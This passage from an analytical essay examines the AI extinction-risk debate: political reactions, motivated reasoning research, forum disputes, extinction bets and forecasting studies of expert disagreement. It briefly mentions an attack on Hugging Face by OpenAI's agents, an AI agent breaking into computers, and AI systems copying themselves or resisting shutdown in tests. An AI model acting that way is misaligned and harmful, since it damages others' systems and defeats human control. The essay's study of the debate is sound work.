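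The administration gave conflicting accounts of the motive. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would bankrupt them. Vice President JD Vance suspected a "Trojan horse", which The New Republic's *Trump and JD Vance Completely Shut Down Calls for AI Guardrails* takes to mean that large companies want an advantage over competitors. The same rules are unlikely to both bankrupt these companies and give them an advantage. Money also doesn't explain Coxon's behavior well, since he told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before his equity would have vested. The partisan label doesn't fit everyone either. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, called the risk "scary as hell".

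Commentators used "doomer" more loosely. PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026) uses the word in its headline but argues that people should listen to the warnings and that calling them a manufactured hoax is unhelpful. Before the summer's incidents, Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* had applied the word to the administration itself, because a powerful new model was making officials reconsider their contempt for AI safety.

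"Accelerationist" also hid differences inside the government. An industry source quoted in Los Angeles Times' *It's going to be fine* (2026) described most of the administration that way, but named the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Office of the National Cyber Director as the most concerned about AI advancing unchecked. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, dismissed the reaction to Coxon's warning as a "doom loop". Two months later, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'*, he was discussing national standards for reporting AI safety incidents as vice chair of Trump's AI task force. These positions are compatible, because someone can reject a forecast of extinction and still want incidents such as an AI agent breaking into computers to be reported.

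## Group identity and loyalty

People whose friends, housemates and colleagues all fear that AI will cause human extinction have a personal stake in the question, as do people whose friends mock that fear. Identity-protective reasoning means judging evidence by whether it suits one's own group. People who reason this way believe what they say, so an anonymous survey wouldn't detect it.

### Kahan's experiment

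Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, tested the idea on 1,111 American adults. They first used word problems to measure each person's numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. Each participant then saw a table of results from an invented study, which was about either a new cream for skin rashes or whether a ban on carrying concealed handguns reduces crime. The researchers kept the numbers the same but swapped the column headings, so the results showed the cream or the ban working in half of the versions and backfiring in the other half.

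The tables were hard to read correctly. These simplified numbers contain the same trap:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 225 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 85 | 15 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 85% of those who didn't use it, so the users did worse. Many people conclude that the cream works because they notice that 225 is more than 75, or more than 85.

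The most numerate participants did much better than the others on the skin cream problem. On the gun ban question, answers split along political lines, most widely among the most numerate. Kahan and colleagues think these people used their skill selectively. In their account, people can accept the first answer that comes to mind if they like it and look again if they don't, but only a numerate person is likely to find the correct answer on the second look.

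Siding with the group can be sensible for an individual. One citizen's opinion about guns or the climate has almost no effect on policy, so being wrong does them no harm. But someone who disagrees with friends can lose their trust, and sometimes a job. Kahan and colleagues add that few factual questions become symbols of loyalty. Americans don't divide into camps over whether antibiotics work, for example.

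Later studies have mostly cast doubt on the finding about numeracy. Connor, Sullivan and colleagues (2019), in *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning*, gave 746 Western Europeans a similar task about immigration. Participants also read the data in line with their values, but the most numerate were no more polarized than the rest. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), a large study, also failed to reproduce the finding. An earlier failure to replicate it is more doubtful. Cultural Cognition Project's *Key Insight* (2017), a guest post on the blog of Kahan's own research group, questioned whether that study, which set out to test a way of reducing bias, was a convincing replication.

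Researchers also disagree about what a wrong answer means. Some participants may read the table correctly and still give the answer that favours their side, so later experimenters have offered money for correct answers. Others may have good reason to doubt the table. A person who has read ten studies in which gun bans reduced crime should check an eleventh more carefully if it finds the opposite, but that extra care would look like loyalty in Kahan's data.

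The claim that people tend to interpret data the way their group would like has held up better than the claim that intelligent people do this more. Critics who say that rationalists' intelligence makes them better at fooling themselves are relying on the second, less well-supported claim.

### When friends, housing and jobs depend on it

An engineer might work for an AI safety charity, share a house with three people who do the same, and have met her partner at a conference on existential risk. If she came to think that the risk of extinction from AI was one in a million, the actual danger would stay the same, but she might have to find a new job, home and friends. An engineer at an AI startup who came to think that the risk was 50% would face similar losses and could also lose his shares.

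If Kahan is right, both engineers will look harder for flaws in a study that threatens their position than in an equally good one that supports it. The difference should be largest among people with the most to lose, and should disappear on questions where a person's answer doesn't indicate which group they belong to, such as how fast chip prices will fall.

The comparison with voters is imperfect, though. The first engineer is spending her career on the problem, so a mistake would harm her far more than a mistaken opinion about gun control would harm a voter. Her community may also punish dissent less than a political party would, since LessWrong readers have given high scores to several attacks on the majority view. Nobody seems to have adapted Kahan's design to test how much these differences matter. Researchers could show users of LessWrong, r/singularity and SneerClub the same table,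 describing it to some as a test of a skin cream and to others as a test of whether a safety technique stops AI systems from deceiving people.

### Counting reactions on a climate forum

In *How do climate change skeptics engage with opposing views?*, Oswald and Bright (2021) measured how an online group responds to opposition on a subject other than AI. They studied r/climateskeptics, a Reddit board with more than 50,000 posts and 350,000 comments, where most people doubt mainstream climate science but opponents also post.

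One of the researchers read 3,000 randomly chosen posts and marked each as supporting or opposing the board's majority view. The other checked 100 of them and agreed on 86. They used these ratings to estimate the slant of the remaining posts, 92% of which were just links to other sites. For example, two of the 46 posts in the sample that linked to the Daily Caller opposed the majority, so every post with a link to that site got a score of 2/46, or 0.04. Links to the Guardian, which treats climate change as a serious threat, scored only 0.175, because members mostly posted its articles to mock them or to take facts out of context.

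| What they measured | Opposing posts compared with supporting posts |
|---|---|
| Score from votes | About 70% lower |
| Number of comments | 77% to 100% higher |
| Balance of positive and negative words in comments | No clear difference |
| Commenters' previous contributions to the board | About 40% higher |
| Commenters' likelihood of commenting on the board again | About 21% higher |

Members downvoted opposing posts but argued under them at length, and the most committed members were especially likely to join in. Oswald and Bright interpret this as people defending an identity. They conclude that sending opposing information into such a group may strengthen the group.

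That conclusion goes further than the data. The study didn't measure what anyone believed before or after an argument, and some readers who never commented may have changed their minds. There are also more ordinary explanations. Readers who disagree with a post have more reason to comment, since those who agree can just upvote it. Experienced members may simply know the answers. The increase in return visits was greatest in the first minute, at about 50%, and then declined, as one would expect if people were in the middle of an argument. The study also judged tone by counting positive and negative words, which can miss sarcasm.

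Researchers could easily make the same counts on AI forums. Of Bouchard's and Grace's skeptical posts on the EA Forum, the one with the lower score drew more comments, which fits the pattern. A proper study would compare thousands of posts on forums whose members fear extinction and forums whose members mock that fear. If committed members of both kinds of forum comment heavily on threads that challenge their views, the habit can't be evidence that either side is wrong. LessWrong's separate agreement votes would also measure reactions to comments more precisely than Reddit's single score.

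### Fieldwork on the AI safety community

No published study seems to have examined how forum members treat a dissenter. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) is a large-scale analysis, but of the separation between AI safety and AI ethics as research fields. The closest fieldwork is in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), by Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, which covers four activities through which people in AI safety build a community and produce knowledge: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions.

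Ahmed and colleagues describe a typical path into the community. A computer science student joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and discovers the forums. She decides to work on the risks of AI, takes a job building language models and spends her evenings reading safety papers posted by others. By then, her friends, her career and her view of the future all come from the same network. Ahmed and colleagues argue that the community's moral convictions and factual claims have fused, so outsiders need to understand the culture to evaluate the claims.

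*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws on this fieldwork to propose that researchers publish their work in a form outsiders can check, because the community relies so heavily on trust and reputation that its members could all make the same mistake. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* raises a similar concern, that people who fear existential risk escaped academia's drawbacks by building their own intellectual world but may have lost some of academia's strengths.

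The path that Ahmed and colleagues describe creates the conditions for identity-protective reasoning, but it doesn't show that people on it reason that way. A student who went into cancer research might also get friends, a career and a set of beliefs from one network. Views within the AI safety community also seem to vary more than an outsider might expect. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), 17 experts who were asked to avoid deferring to others gave differing answers about how AI might cause a catastrophe, what would prevent it and what mistakes the community had made.

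### The Mechanize dispute

In 2025 several researchers left Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, and founded Mechanize, a company that aims to speed up the automation of work. One of them was Matthew Barnett, who had spent years on the EA Forum criticising the case for slowing AI. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US called him a "sellout and traitor" on X.

Barnett replied on the EA Forum that he still considered himself an effective altruist in the ways that matter. He still believed in using evidence to improve the world, choosing problems by their scale, and giving weight to foreigners and animals. He complained that slowing AI had become a "sacred" value that united much of the community more strongly than those principles, although it depended on uncertain and, in his opinion, questionable factual assumptions. He said that such reactions resembled cult behaviour.

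A critic replied that people were accusing the founder of betrayal for accepting money for AI safety and then using the results for the opposite purpose, not merely for founding a company. After another user objected, the critic corrected the description of the funding, saying that the funders had wanted to understand AI trends without accidentally speeding AI up, not to pay people to slow it down.

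Barnett denied the second part too. He said Mechanize was a new company with separate funding, that it did not plan to make meaningful use of the benchmarks, data or tools from his earlier jobs, and that he had never redirected money meant for slowing AI. He also thought it absurd that an employee should owe permanent loyalty to the opinions of a former employer's donors. Chris Leong, another forum user, said "meaningfully" could cover a lot. Barnett objected that people were treating an accusation as credible even though he had denied it and nobody had produced evidence. Leong replied that many in the community, himself included, had been too trusting of OpenAI and of Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX. Barnett later conceded that calling the behaviour cult-like had probably made the argument more heated.

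Several people who disliked Mechanize defended Barnett against the charge of being a sellout. One argued that a sellout betrays his own principles, whereas Barnett thinks Mechanize is good for the world, or at least not bad. The same commenter said that Barnett had not betrayed the cause of slowing AI either, because he had never joined it and had publicly argued against it for at least two and a half years. This commenter found only the charge of disloyalty to the community harder to dismiss, because many people had assumed that Epoch was a safety organisation and that its staff were on their side. Another participant thought that people who take a funder's money have a duty not to work for its opponents for some time afterwards, but would probably have said that Barnett had not broken that duty.

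The argument then turned to whether Elmore belonged to the effective altruism community. Barnett had called her a prominent member. Some users replied that many effective altruists consider her campaign fringe and that she doesn't speak for the movement. Others pointed out that she had organised effective altruists at Harvard, written a very influential forum post and based her career on the movement's principles. Both the accuser and the accused had spent years in the movement, and each had critics who wanted to keep their distance.

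A complaint about misused money can sound identical to one about disloyalty, but it should apply regardless of which side a researcher joins. Suppose other researchers had left Epoch with the same skills and contacts to campaign for a ban on advanced AI. Someone who objects to Barnett because donors paid for neutral research should object to them as well. If they object only to Barnett, they are angry about the side he chose. They may still have a good reason, since a person who thinks Mechanize makes extinction more likely would naturally judge it more harshly than a campaign for a ban.

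Leong's strongest argument was that Mechanize had damaged trust and would make it harder for funders to support forecasting groups whose staff hold a range of views, because any of those staff might leave to speed up AI. If funders respond by hiring only people they are sure of, forecasters will agree more, and outsiders will learn less from their agreement. Calling those who leave traitors would have much the same effect by discouraging applicants.

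Loyalty doesn't explain everyone's behaviour. In a LessWrong discussion in September 2025, Oliver Habryka said he didn't consider the psychologist Geoffrey Miller a member in good standing because of the insults Miller posts on X, although Miller also campaigns against the dangers of AI. An opponent answered that Habryka had been rude online himself, and worried that only insiders get the benefit of the doubt. Another participant had similarly found that they had to be painstakingly polite and answer the usual objections in advance to get a fair hearing for a conclusion that contradicted one of the community's basic premises. Readers don't see this extra work, so a forum looks more open to them than it feels to a dissenter.

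### "Consider chilling out in 2028"

*Consider chilling out in 2028*, a 2025 LessWrong post by the user Valentine, suggests that the group's fear has an emotional source. Valentine joined the rationalist community in 2011 and thinks AI is a real concern, but finds the tone of the discussion desperate, as if people were "excited and transfixed by the horror". The post compares the discussion to a Shepard tone, a sound that seems to keep rising in pitch but actually repeats.

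Valentine tentatively suggests that many members carry distress from before they could talk. They can express it only by describing the world as horrifying. When others agree that everything is terrible, they feel heard for a moment but not comforted, so the next description has to be worse. The real dangers of AI make this pattern harder to notice, because anyone who mentions the emotion seems to be dismissing the danger.

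Valentine also criticises the strategy of frightening people, arguing that fear makes sense in a burning house, where people can run, but exhausts people trapped in a house that sinks into quicksand over decades. The post blames two decades of fear for burnout, manipulation and contempt for ordinary people, and Valentine would like the community to describe a future it wants. Valentine asks readers to stop and reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in January 2028 still feels much as it did in mid-2025.

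Many commenters thought the date was wrong. One said that most people he knew with fairly short timelines considered 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would contradict few forecasts. Valentine hadn't known this, having mostly heard people worry about the next few years. A small calculation supports the commenter. If someone gives equal weight to a view with a 25% chance of AGI by January 2028 and a view with a 5% chance, and AGI hasn't arrived by then, the weight on the first view falls only from 50% to 44%. The calculation also leaves out how dangerous AGI would be whenever it came, as another commenter pointed out.

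Others objected to the explanation itself. One called it too close to the Bulverism that C. S. Lewis mocked. Another wrote that whether superintelligence is dangerous doesn't depend on whether Hinton, Bengio and Yudkowsky "were held as a baby". This objection is valid against anyone who uses the trauma theory to reject the arguments about AI risk. Valentine doesn't quite do that, and admits that someone sure of the arguments could reasonably ignore the theory as a hard-to-disprove distraction. But Valentine still concludes that the danger is "probably not as dire as it always seems", which infant distress alone can't support.

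One commenter proposed testing the theory with a standard mood questionnaire or heart-rate data from smartwatches, to see whether people feel worse after becoming convinced of the risk and whether treatment that improves their mood also changes their beliefs. Another thought the forums' preoccupation with dates was evidence for the theory, because dates matter much more to a frightened person than to someone planning research. A third was a counterexample, because they described themselves as grimmer and more traumatised than most people there but had much longer timelines.

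The post's warning about health deserves attention even if its theory is wrong. One commenter knew a student who came to believe that everyone must work at full speed or die, took on far too much and had a breakdown. Other commenters said the description didn't fit them at all. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 has already made it harder to say that the situation feels the same as in 2025, which was the condition Valentine set.

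### Pressure that nobody notices

People can also conform when they have nothing to protect. A 2026 LessWrong post distinguishes active pressure, which people recognise and can resist, from passive pressure, which determines what seems reasonable to them. After hearing people compare Anthropic's progress with the scenario in *AI 2027*, the post's author asked some of the company's employees to promise not to treat the scenario as a target. They responded as if accused of being unusually weak-willed. This worried the author more, because people who think only the weak-willed are at risk won't watch for the effect in themselves.

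The post's main analogy is Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip. The author argues that progress was so regular because the industry treated the trend as a schedule, and that engineers probably relaxed a little, without realising it, when they were ahead. A commenter replied that for several months AI companies had believed they were behind the *AI 2027* schedule and had tried as hard as they could anyway. The author found this somewhat reassuring. Neither had measurements of how hard anyone worked. Chip companies also planned openly around the trend, so Moore's law is a poor example of pressure that nobody notices.

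The author recommends writing down what you believe and why, so you can check later whether your view drifted toward your colleagues' without new evidence. This would also help forum users, including those confident their opinions are their own. The author admits that people who resist a consensus without an obvious reason usually come across as jerks. This is a social consequence of the kind Kahan describes, even though nobody intends it as a punishment.

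### Critics with an identity of their own

A person can also build an identity around not being a rationalist. On SneerClub, where moderators locked a thread in which a member took AI risk seriously, people could lose standing by conceding a point to Yudkowsky, just as they could on LessWrong by mocking him. AI ethics researchers, who focus on harms such as discrimination, also have a material reason for rivalry, since they compete with AI safety researchers for funding and public attention.

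One sign of group identity is seeing the other side as all alike. The description of the podcast episode *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed* presents AI safety as a community propped up by its own "spiral of reproduced urgency", with much of it "rooted in American anti-China sentiment". That fits people who want the United States to build AGI first much better than it fits those who want every country to stop, who are among the most frightened. Worried forum users make the same mistake when they treat every critic as someone who hasn't done the reading.

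Researchers could test for this bias by asking critics to rate a claim such as "some AI systems resist being shut down in tests", randomly credited to either Yudkowsky or a computer scientist with no link to the rationalists. They could also ask LessWrong users to rate a reassuring claim, randomly credited to either LeCun or a respected member of the site. If the name changes the ratings by more than the sources' track records justify, group identity is a likely explanation.

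### When outsiders adopt the marker

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public statement on the speed of AI development. Concern about that speed had long been a sign of belonging to a fairly small community, but such a sign becomes less useful for identifying members when outsiders start to use it. For example, if 80% of the community but only 2% of other technology workers want to slow AI, learning that a technology worker wants to slow it makes the odds that they belong to the community 40 times higher. If support among the other workers rises to 40%, learning this only doubles the odds.

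People should find it easier to think about the question calmly now that their answer no longer determines whether they belong with the rationalists. It is unclear how many of the signatories were outsiders. Ahmed and colleagues had already found members of the AI safety community throughout the technology industry, so some of the 1,100 signatories had probably held this view for years. A survey asking signatories when they first read LessWrong or joined an effective altruism group would help distinguish longtime community members from new supporters.

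A group that loses one marker may also adopt a stricter one. People who want to stop AI development could decide that supporting a slower pace is no longer enough, and that anyone who takes extinction risk seriously must refuse to work for an AI company. The 1,100 employees would not have met that standard, since they all worked for AI companies when they signed.

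## Bets, joint studies and other ways of testing a disagreement

People who disagree about AI extinction can bet on it, join a study with their opponents, or follow discussion rules designed to identify where they disagree. People who bet risk something on their estimates, though it is often hard to tell what they believe. In studies so far, long, organised discussion has changed people's estimates very little.

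### Betting on extinction

Someone who bets that AI will kill everyone can't collect if they are right, so the skeptic usually pays first. The worrier can spend the money at once, but has to pay back a larger sum later if people are still alive.

Suppose the skeptic pays a stake S, the worrier owes k times that amount if the world survives, and the worrier puts the chance of extinction before the deadline at p. The worrier receives S for certain and expects to repay (1 − p)kS. Ignoring interest and the chance of default, the worrier gains if

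S > (1 − p)kS, which means p > 1 − 1/k

If the repayment is double the stake, the break-even probability of extinction is 50%. If it is triple, the break-even probability is 67%. The worrier gains above the break-even probability and the skeptic gains below it, so both should want the bet only if the worrier's estimate is above it and the skeptic's is below.

The economist Bryan Caplan made the best-known bet of this kind with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid $100, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI hasn't ended the world by 1 January 2030 (Caplan 2017). Caplan saw it mainly as a bet on interest rates, since earning 5.5% a year above inflation would also double his money by 2030. Scott Sumner, another economist, asked how the bet differed from any other loan, since nobody would repay a mortgage after the end of the world either. He still thought the bet was worthwhile if its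 purpose was to get two prominent people on record.

Yudkowsky's side of the bet is hard to interpret. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, and he joked that he was using Caplan's luck to keep the world in existence. He also warned readers that his bet with Caplan didn't necessarily reflect a firm belief.

### Grilo against Colbourn

In 2024 Vasco Grilo made a much larger bet with Greg Colbourn. Grilo put the chance of extinction over ten years at about one in a million, while Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of bringing doom. Under the terms set out in *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* (Grilo, 2024), Grilo gave €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay €20,000, adjusted for US inflation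 since April 2024, to Grilo or an organisation of his choice, probably an animal charity. The payment is due in January 2028.

The risk of extinction hardly affected Grilo's calculation. For a skeptic this confident, the main risk is that the other person won't pay. Shares have historically returned about 5% a year above inflation, so his €10,000 would have grown to about €12,000 if invested in shares. He therefore needed to get back at least 60% of the €20,000 on average, and expected about 90%.

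Colbourn told commenters that he saw about a 50% chance of never having to repay, almost exactly the break-even point. He accepted mainly to show that he meant what he said, but also because he thought PauseAI could do far more with €10,000 in 2024 than with twice as much in 2028, and because he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived.

Zach Stein-Perlman, another forum user, argued that the bet was bad for Colbourn whatever Colbourn believed about AI. Colbourn could have borrowed €10,000, given it to PauseAI and paid back about €15,000 four years later. Extinction would cancel a loan as well as a bet, so the cheaper debt is better however likely extinction is. The bet required Colbourn to repay double in under four years, which amounts to interest of about 21% a year on top of inflation. Colbourn answered that he had no stable income and couldn't get a bank loan.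 He said he could borrow against cryptocurrency at about 10%, but that the rate might rise above 15%. Even at 15%, he would have owed only about €16,700.

Another commenter disliked people accepting poor bets for publicity, because observers can then no longer infer what the bettors believe. This is a fair criticism of the bet as a measure of belief, since Colbourn's reasons for betting would also have justified it for someone with a considerably lower estimate. Still, he will lose a substantial sum if he is wrong, unlike people who only post a number.

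He went further and offered to bet up to $250,000, preferably against someone who wants AI to advance faster. Several EA Forum users were willing to take the skeptical side, but they needed a guarantee that he would pay. He had heard that a contract secured on his house probably wouldn't be enforceable. If he instead locked up €20,000 for every €10,000 he received, the skeptic would be sure of payment, but he would have less money to spend on preventing extinction than if he had never bet.

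Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that Colbourn has now also taken a smaller bet with him. Caplan paid $250 and will get back $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives to 1 January 2030. He wrote that nobody else had offered to take Yudkowsky's side since 2017, even though faster AI progress should have made the bet more attractive to people who expect doom.

### Why don't they borrow?

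Caplan also said he had never met anyone who expected doom and was borrowing heavily to enjoy their last years. He thought people who took that view seriously would obviously do so. Grilo had earlier encouraged skeptics on the EA Forum to ask a similar question of people with extreme views, namely whether they were seeking loans to fund work on AI risk.

One participant in that discussion called this fraud. Another replied that borrowers who intend to repay if the world survives aren't deceiving anyone. Habryka had a more practical objection, that people who spend borrowed money lose the means to pay it back. They can borrow a little against future wages, but lenders know they can declare bankruptcy. He said he knew of no loan that would let someone benefit substantially from predicting doom.

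Suppose someone has $100,000 in savings, borrows $50,000 and spends it. If the world survives, she has to repay the loan from her savings. She could have spent $50,000 of her savings instead and avoided the interest. Borrowing lets her spend more than she owns only if a lender trusts her to repay from money she hasn't earned yet, and lenders limit such loans.

Some people borrow a little more because of their forecasts. Daniel Kokotajlo said his forecasts were why his family hadn't paid off its student loans and why he had financed a car over the longest possible period, though he could have paid cash. He would have accepted a cheap $10,000 loan if someone had offered it, but he hadn't looked for one.

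Caplan's argument has some force against people who are nearly certain that everyone will die within a few years, but little against someone who puts the risk at 20% by 2050, because she still sees an 80% chance of having to live with her debts. People can also show their sincerity in other ways. One participant in the EA Forum discussion had taken a pay cut of at least $100,000 a year to work on AI risk.

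### Bets that both sides can live to settle

Bets on events short of extinction avoid most of these problems. Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, published one such bet. Marcus will donate $2,000 to charity if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, and otherwise Brundage will donate $20,000. Brundage would have to be more than 91% confident to expect to come out ahead, so accepting those odds is a strong public commitment. They appointed a panel of judges to decide who won, whereas Caplan's *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky* describes a $5,000 bet on economic change by 2044 that Caplan himself will judge.

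Bettors have sometimes publicly changed their minds before the deadline. Two people bet that AI progress would be slow enough to miss nearly all of a list of milestones. In the comments on a prediction market about the bet, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of them said that he expected to lose and that his timelines had been "simply too long". In the discussion of *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, the bettor who had predicted a crash lowered his estimate of his chance of winning to one in four and later to one in eight, because AI companies' revenues kept growing.

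These two people changed their views despite having a financial and social interest in looking right. One moved toward expecting faster AI progress, and the other became less confident of a crash. Events seem to have persuaded them, though agreeing on terms in advance made those events harder to explain away. Neither bet covered extinction, and a person can lose a bet about benchmarks or revenue and still have no reason to revise their estimate of whether AI will kill everyone.

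### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament tested whether argument could bring people's views closer together before events settled the question. From June to October, experts and superforecasters explained their forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The organisers rewarded persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views by the end.

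The gap was also wide for disasters short of extinction. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, compared with about 2% for the median superforecaster.

Critics questioned whether the tournament had been a proper test. Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI and couldn't absorb them while also answering a dozen other questions. One participant hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning, and another said that discussion tailed off over the months.

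### Eleven skeptics and eleven worriers

The institute designed its next study, an adversarial collaboration, partly to answer these complaints. In this format, people who disagree work together to find out why. The study ran in April and May 2023, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues published the results in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, recommended some of the eleven worried participants, and the others came from a wider search among AI safety and generalist researchers.

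The skeptics first read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why this century might be decisive. Over eight weeks, participants debated on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side. On the calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes, which are questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk. Most skeptics could also question specialists from organisations including DeepMind. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

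| Chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worried group | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |

Measured in odds, the worried group's median estimate was about 330 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 210 times at the end. Even this narrowing exaggerates the effect of the debate. Six worried participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six attributed their change to politicians and the public having begun to take AI risk seriously after GPT-4 came out. Excluding one skeptic who corrected a typing error, five skeptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

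The researchers defined catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse in which the population stayed below a million or the world economy stayed tiny for at least a million years. When they asked instead about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two groups' median estimates were 32% and 1%, so the groups disagreed about more than whether a few people would survive in remote places.

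Misunderstanding doesn't explain much of the gap either. At the end, each side listed the other's best arguments, and these lists largely matched the other side's own. For example, the skeptics listed the claim that nobody knows how to align a powerful AI, and the worried group listed the claim that killing every human is very hard. But some participants still felt misunderstood, and a person can summarise an argument without seeing why others find it convincing.

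### Looking for the question that divides them

Participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and the group made forecasts on the most promising. For each one, they estimated how likely an event was by 2030 and how high the risk of catastrophe would be if it happened. These are the medians for five of the more informative questions:

| Event by 2030 | Worried: chance of event | Worried: risk if it happens | Skeptics: chance of event | Skeptics: risk if it happens |
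|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that an AI can copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
| Respected alignment researchers change their minds | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters change their minds | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Major powers go to war | 11.5% | 40% | 2% | 0.2% |
| A technology able to cause extinction is expected | 40% | 25% | 20% | 0.75% |

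One of the best cruxes was the evaluators' test for dangerous abilities. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning its result would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. If evaluators did find those abilities, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk would rise tenfold, but only to 1%.

Part of this follows from arithmetic. A person who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that they will put it at 1% or higher by 2030, since 10% of 1% is already 0.1%. So no question about the next few years, however good, could look likely to persuade them.

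Long-range expectations separated the groups more clearly. Both thought AI was about 90% likely to surpass humans at almost all economically relevant mental work by 2100. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the skeptics' was 2450. When asked about a wider range of disasters over the next thousand years, including misery and the loss of half the population, they nearly agreed, with the worried group at 40% and the skeptics at 30%.

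### How the forecasts have aged

These estimates are now more than three years old, and the earliest predate ChatGPT. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025.

The institute has since scored the tournament's forecasts on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall, and both underestimated AI progress. In 2026 it reported that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert on its current panel is also substantially underestimating progress.

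That should make people less confident in a date like 2450, because the skeptics relied partly on the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. It has less bearing on extinction, since a forecaster can be wrong about how soon AI will solve hard mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone. The two groups were about equally accurate overall, so an outsider also can't use their records to decide which one to trust about 2100.

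The skeptics in the joint study said that demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 resembles what they had in mind, though it isn't the same as an evaluator finding that an AI can copy itself and survive attempts to shut it down. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would show whether the skeptics have responded to evidence as they predicted.

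### Discussion methods on the forums

LessWrong users have long encouraged one another to name their cruxes, so that they don't spend hours on points that wouldn't change anyone's mind. An exchange under Yarrow Bouchard's post about AGI and 2030 shows how this can help. Bouchard had written that AI wasn't improving faster than Moore's law. A commenter replied that nearly everyone agrees AGI by 2030 would require faster growth than that, so the comparison wasn't a crux for anyone unless Bouchard also thought such growth was unlikely. Bouchard dropped the comparison and rewrote the paragraph, but didn't change the conclusion.

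Two users can also publish a written dialogue, answering each other in turn. This gives them time to think and leaves a record that others can check for evasions. But a dialogue usually ends when the participants get tired, and readers can't tell whether either person's estimate has changed unless both give numbers before and after. There is no sign yet that Clarke's proposal that people say whom they defer to has changed anyone's view of extinction risk.

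The clearest example of someone changing their estimate during a debate comes from the podcast Doom Debates. In the episode *His P(Doom) Doubles At The End* (2025), a mathematics student began with a p(doom) of 3% and doubled it while going through the arguments with the host, Liron Shapira. His new estimate was still far below those of most worried forecasters. A single guest, in an episode advertised by his change of mind, can't show how often such conversations change people's estimates or whether the changes last.

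Shapira (2026) held a similar debate at LessOnline, a conference in Berkeley, that June. He defended the claim that AI will probably cause extinction against one challenger at a time, and the audience voted on when to bring in the next. The votes measured the audience's patience with each challenger, but measuring persuasion would have required asking everyone how likely they thought AI was to cause extinction, both before and after the debate.

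Results from other subjects are more encouraging. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked with an opponent on a disputed question. About 34% said that beliefs had shifted, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% gave more complicated answers, for example that each theory had "evolved a bit". The scholars were describing their own open-mindedness, so these figures may overstate how much beliefs shifted. They could also often run an experiment together, which people arguing about extinction can't do.

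Such projects are also hard to finish. When an EA Forum user proposed a public adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the discussion turned to contests on other topics that Scott Alexander had held on his earlier blog. The contests had taken a lot of work to coordinate, and many teams had dropped out.

### Social bias or different starting assumptions?

Under a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann, as *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* explains it, rational people who start from the same probabilities must end up with the same estimate if they all know one another's current estimates and know that everyone is rational. The 22 participants knew roughly what their opponents thought, yet their estimates stayed far apart, so either they weren't fully rational or they had started from different probabilities.

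The results give some support to the charge of social bias, because each group put weight on whether its own kind of expert would change their minds. The most informative question overall for the skeptics was whether superforecasters would do so. Among the questions settled by 2030, the most informative for the worried group was whether respected alignment researchers would. Some worried participants also worked in a field that Open Philanthropy funds and had been recommended by Open Philanthropy's staff, so they may have had a professional reason not to end the study with a forecast of 1%. The Forecasting Research Institute itself lists motivated reasoning among the possible explanations.

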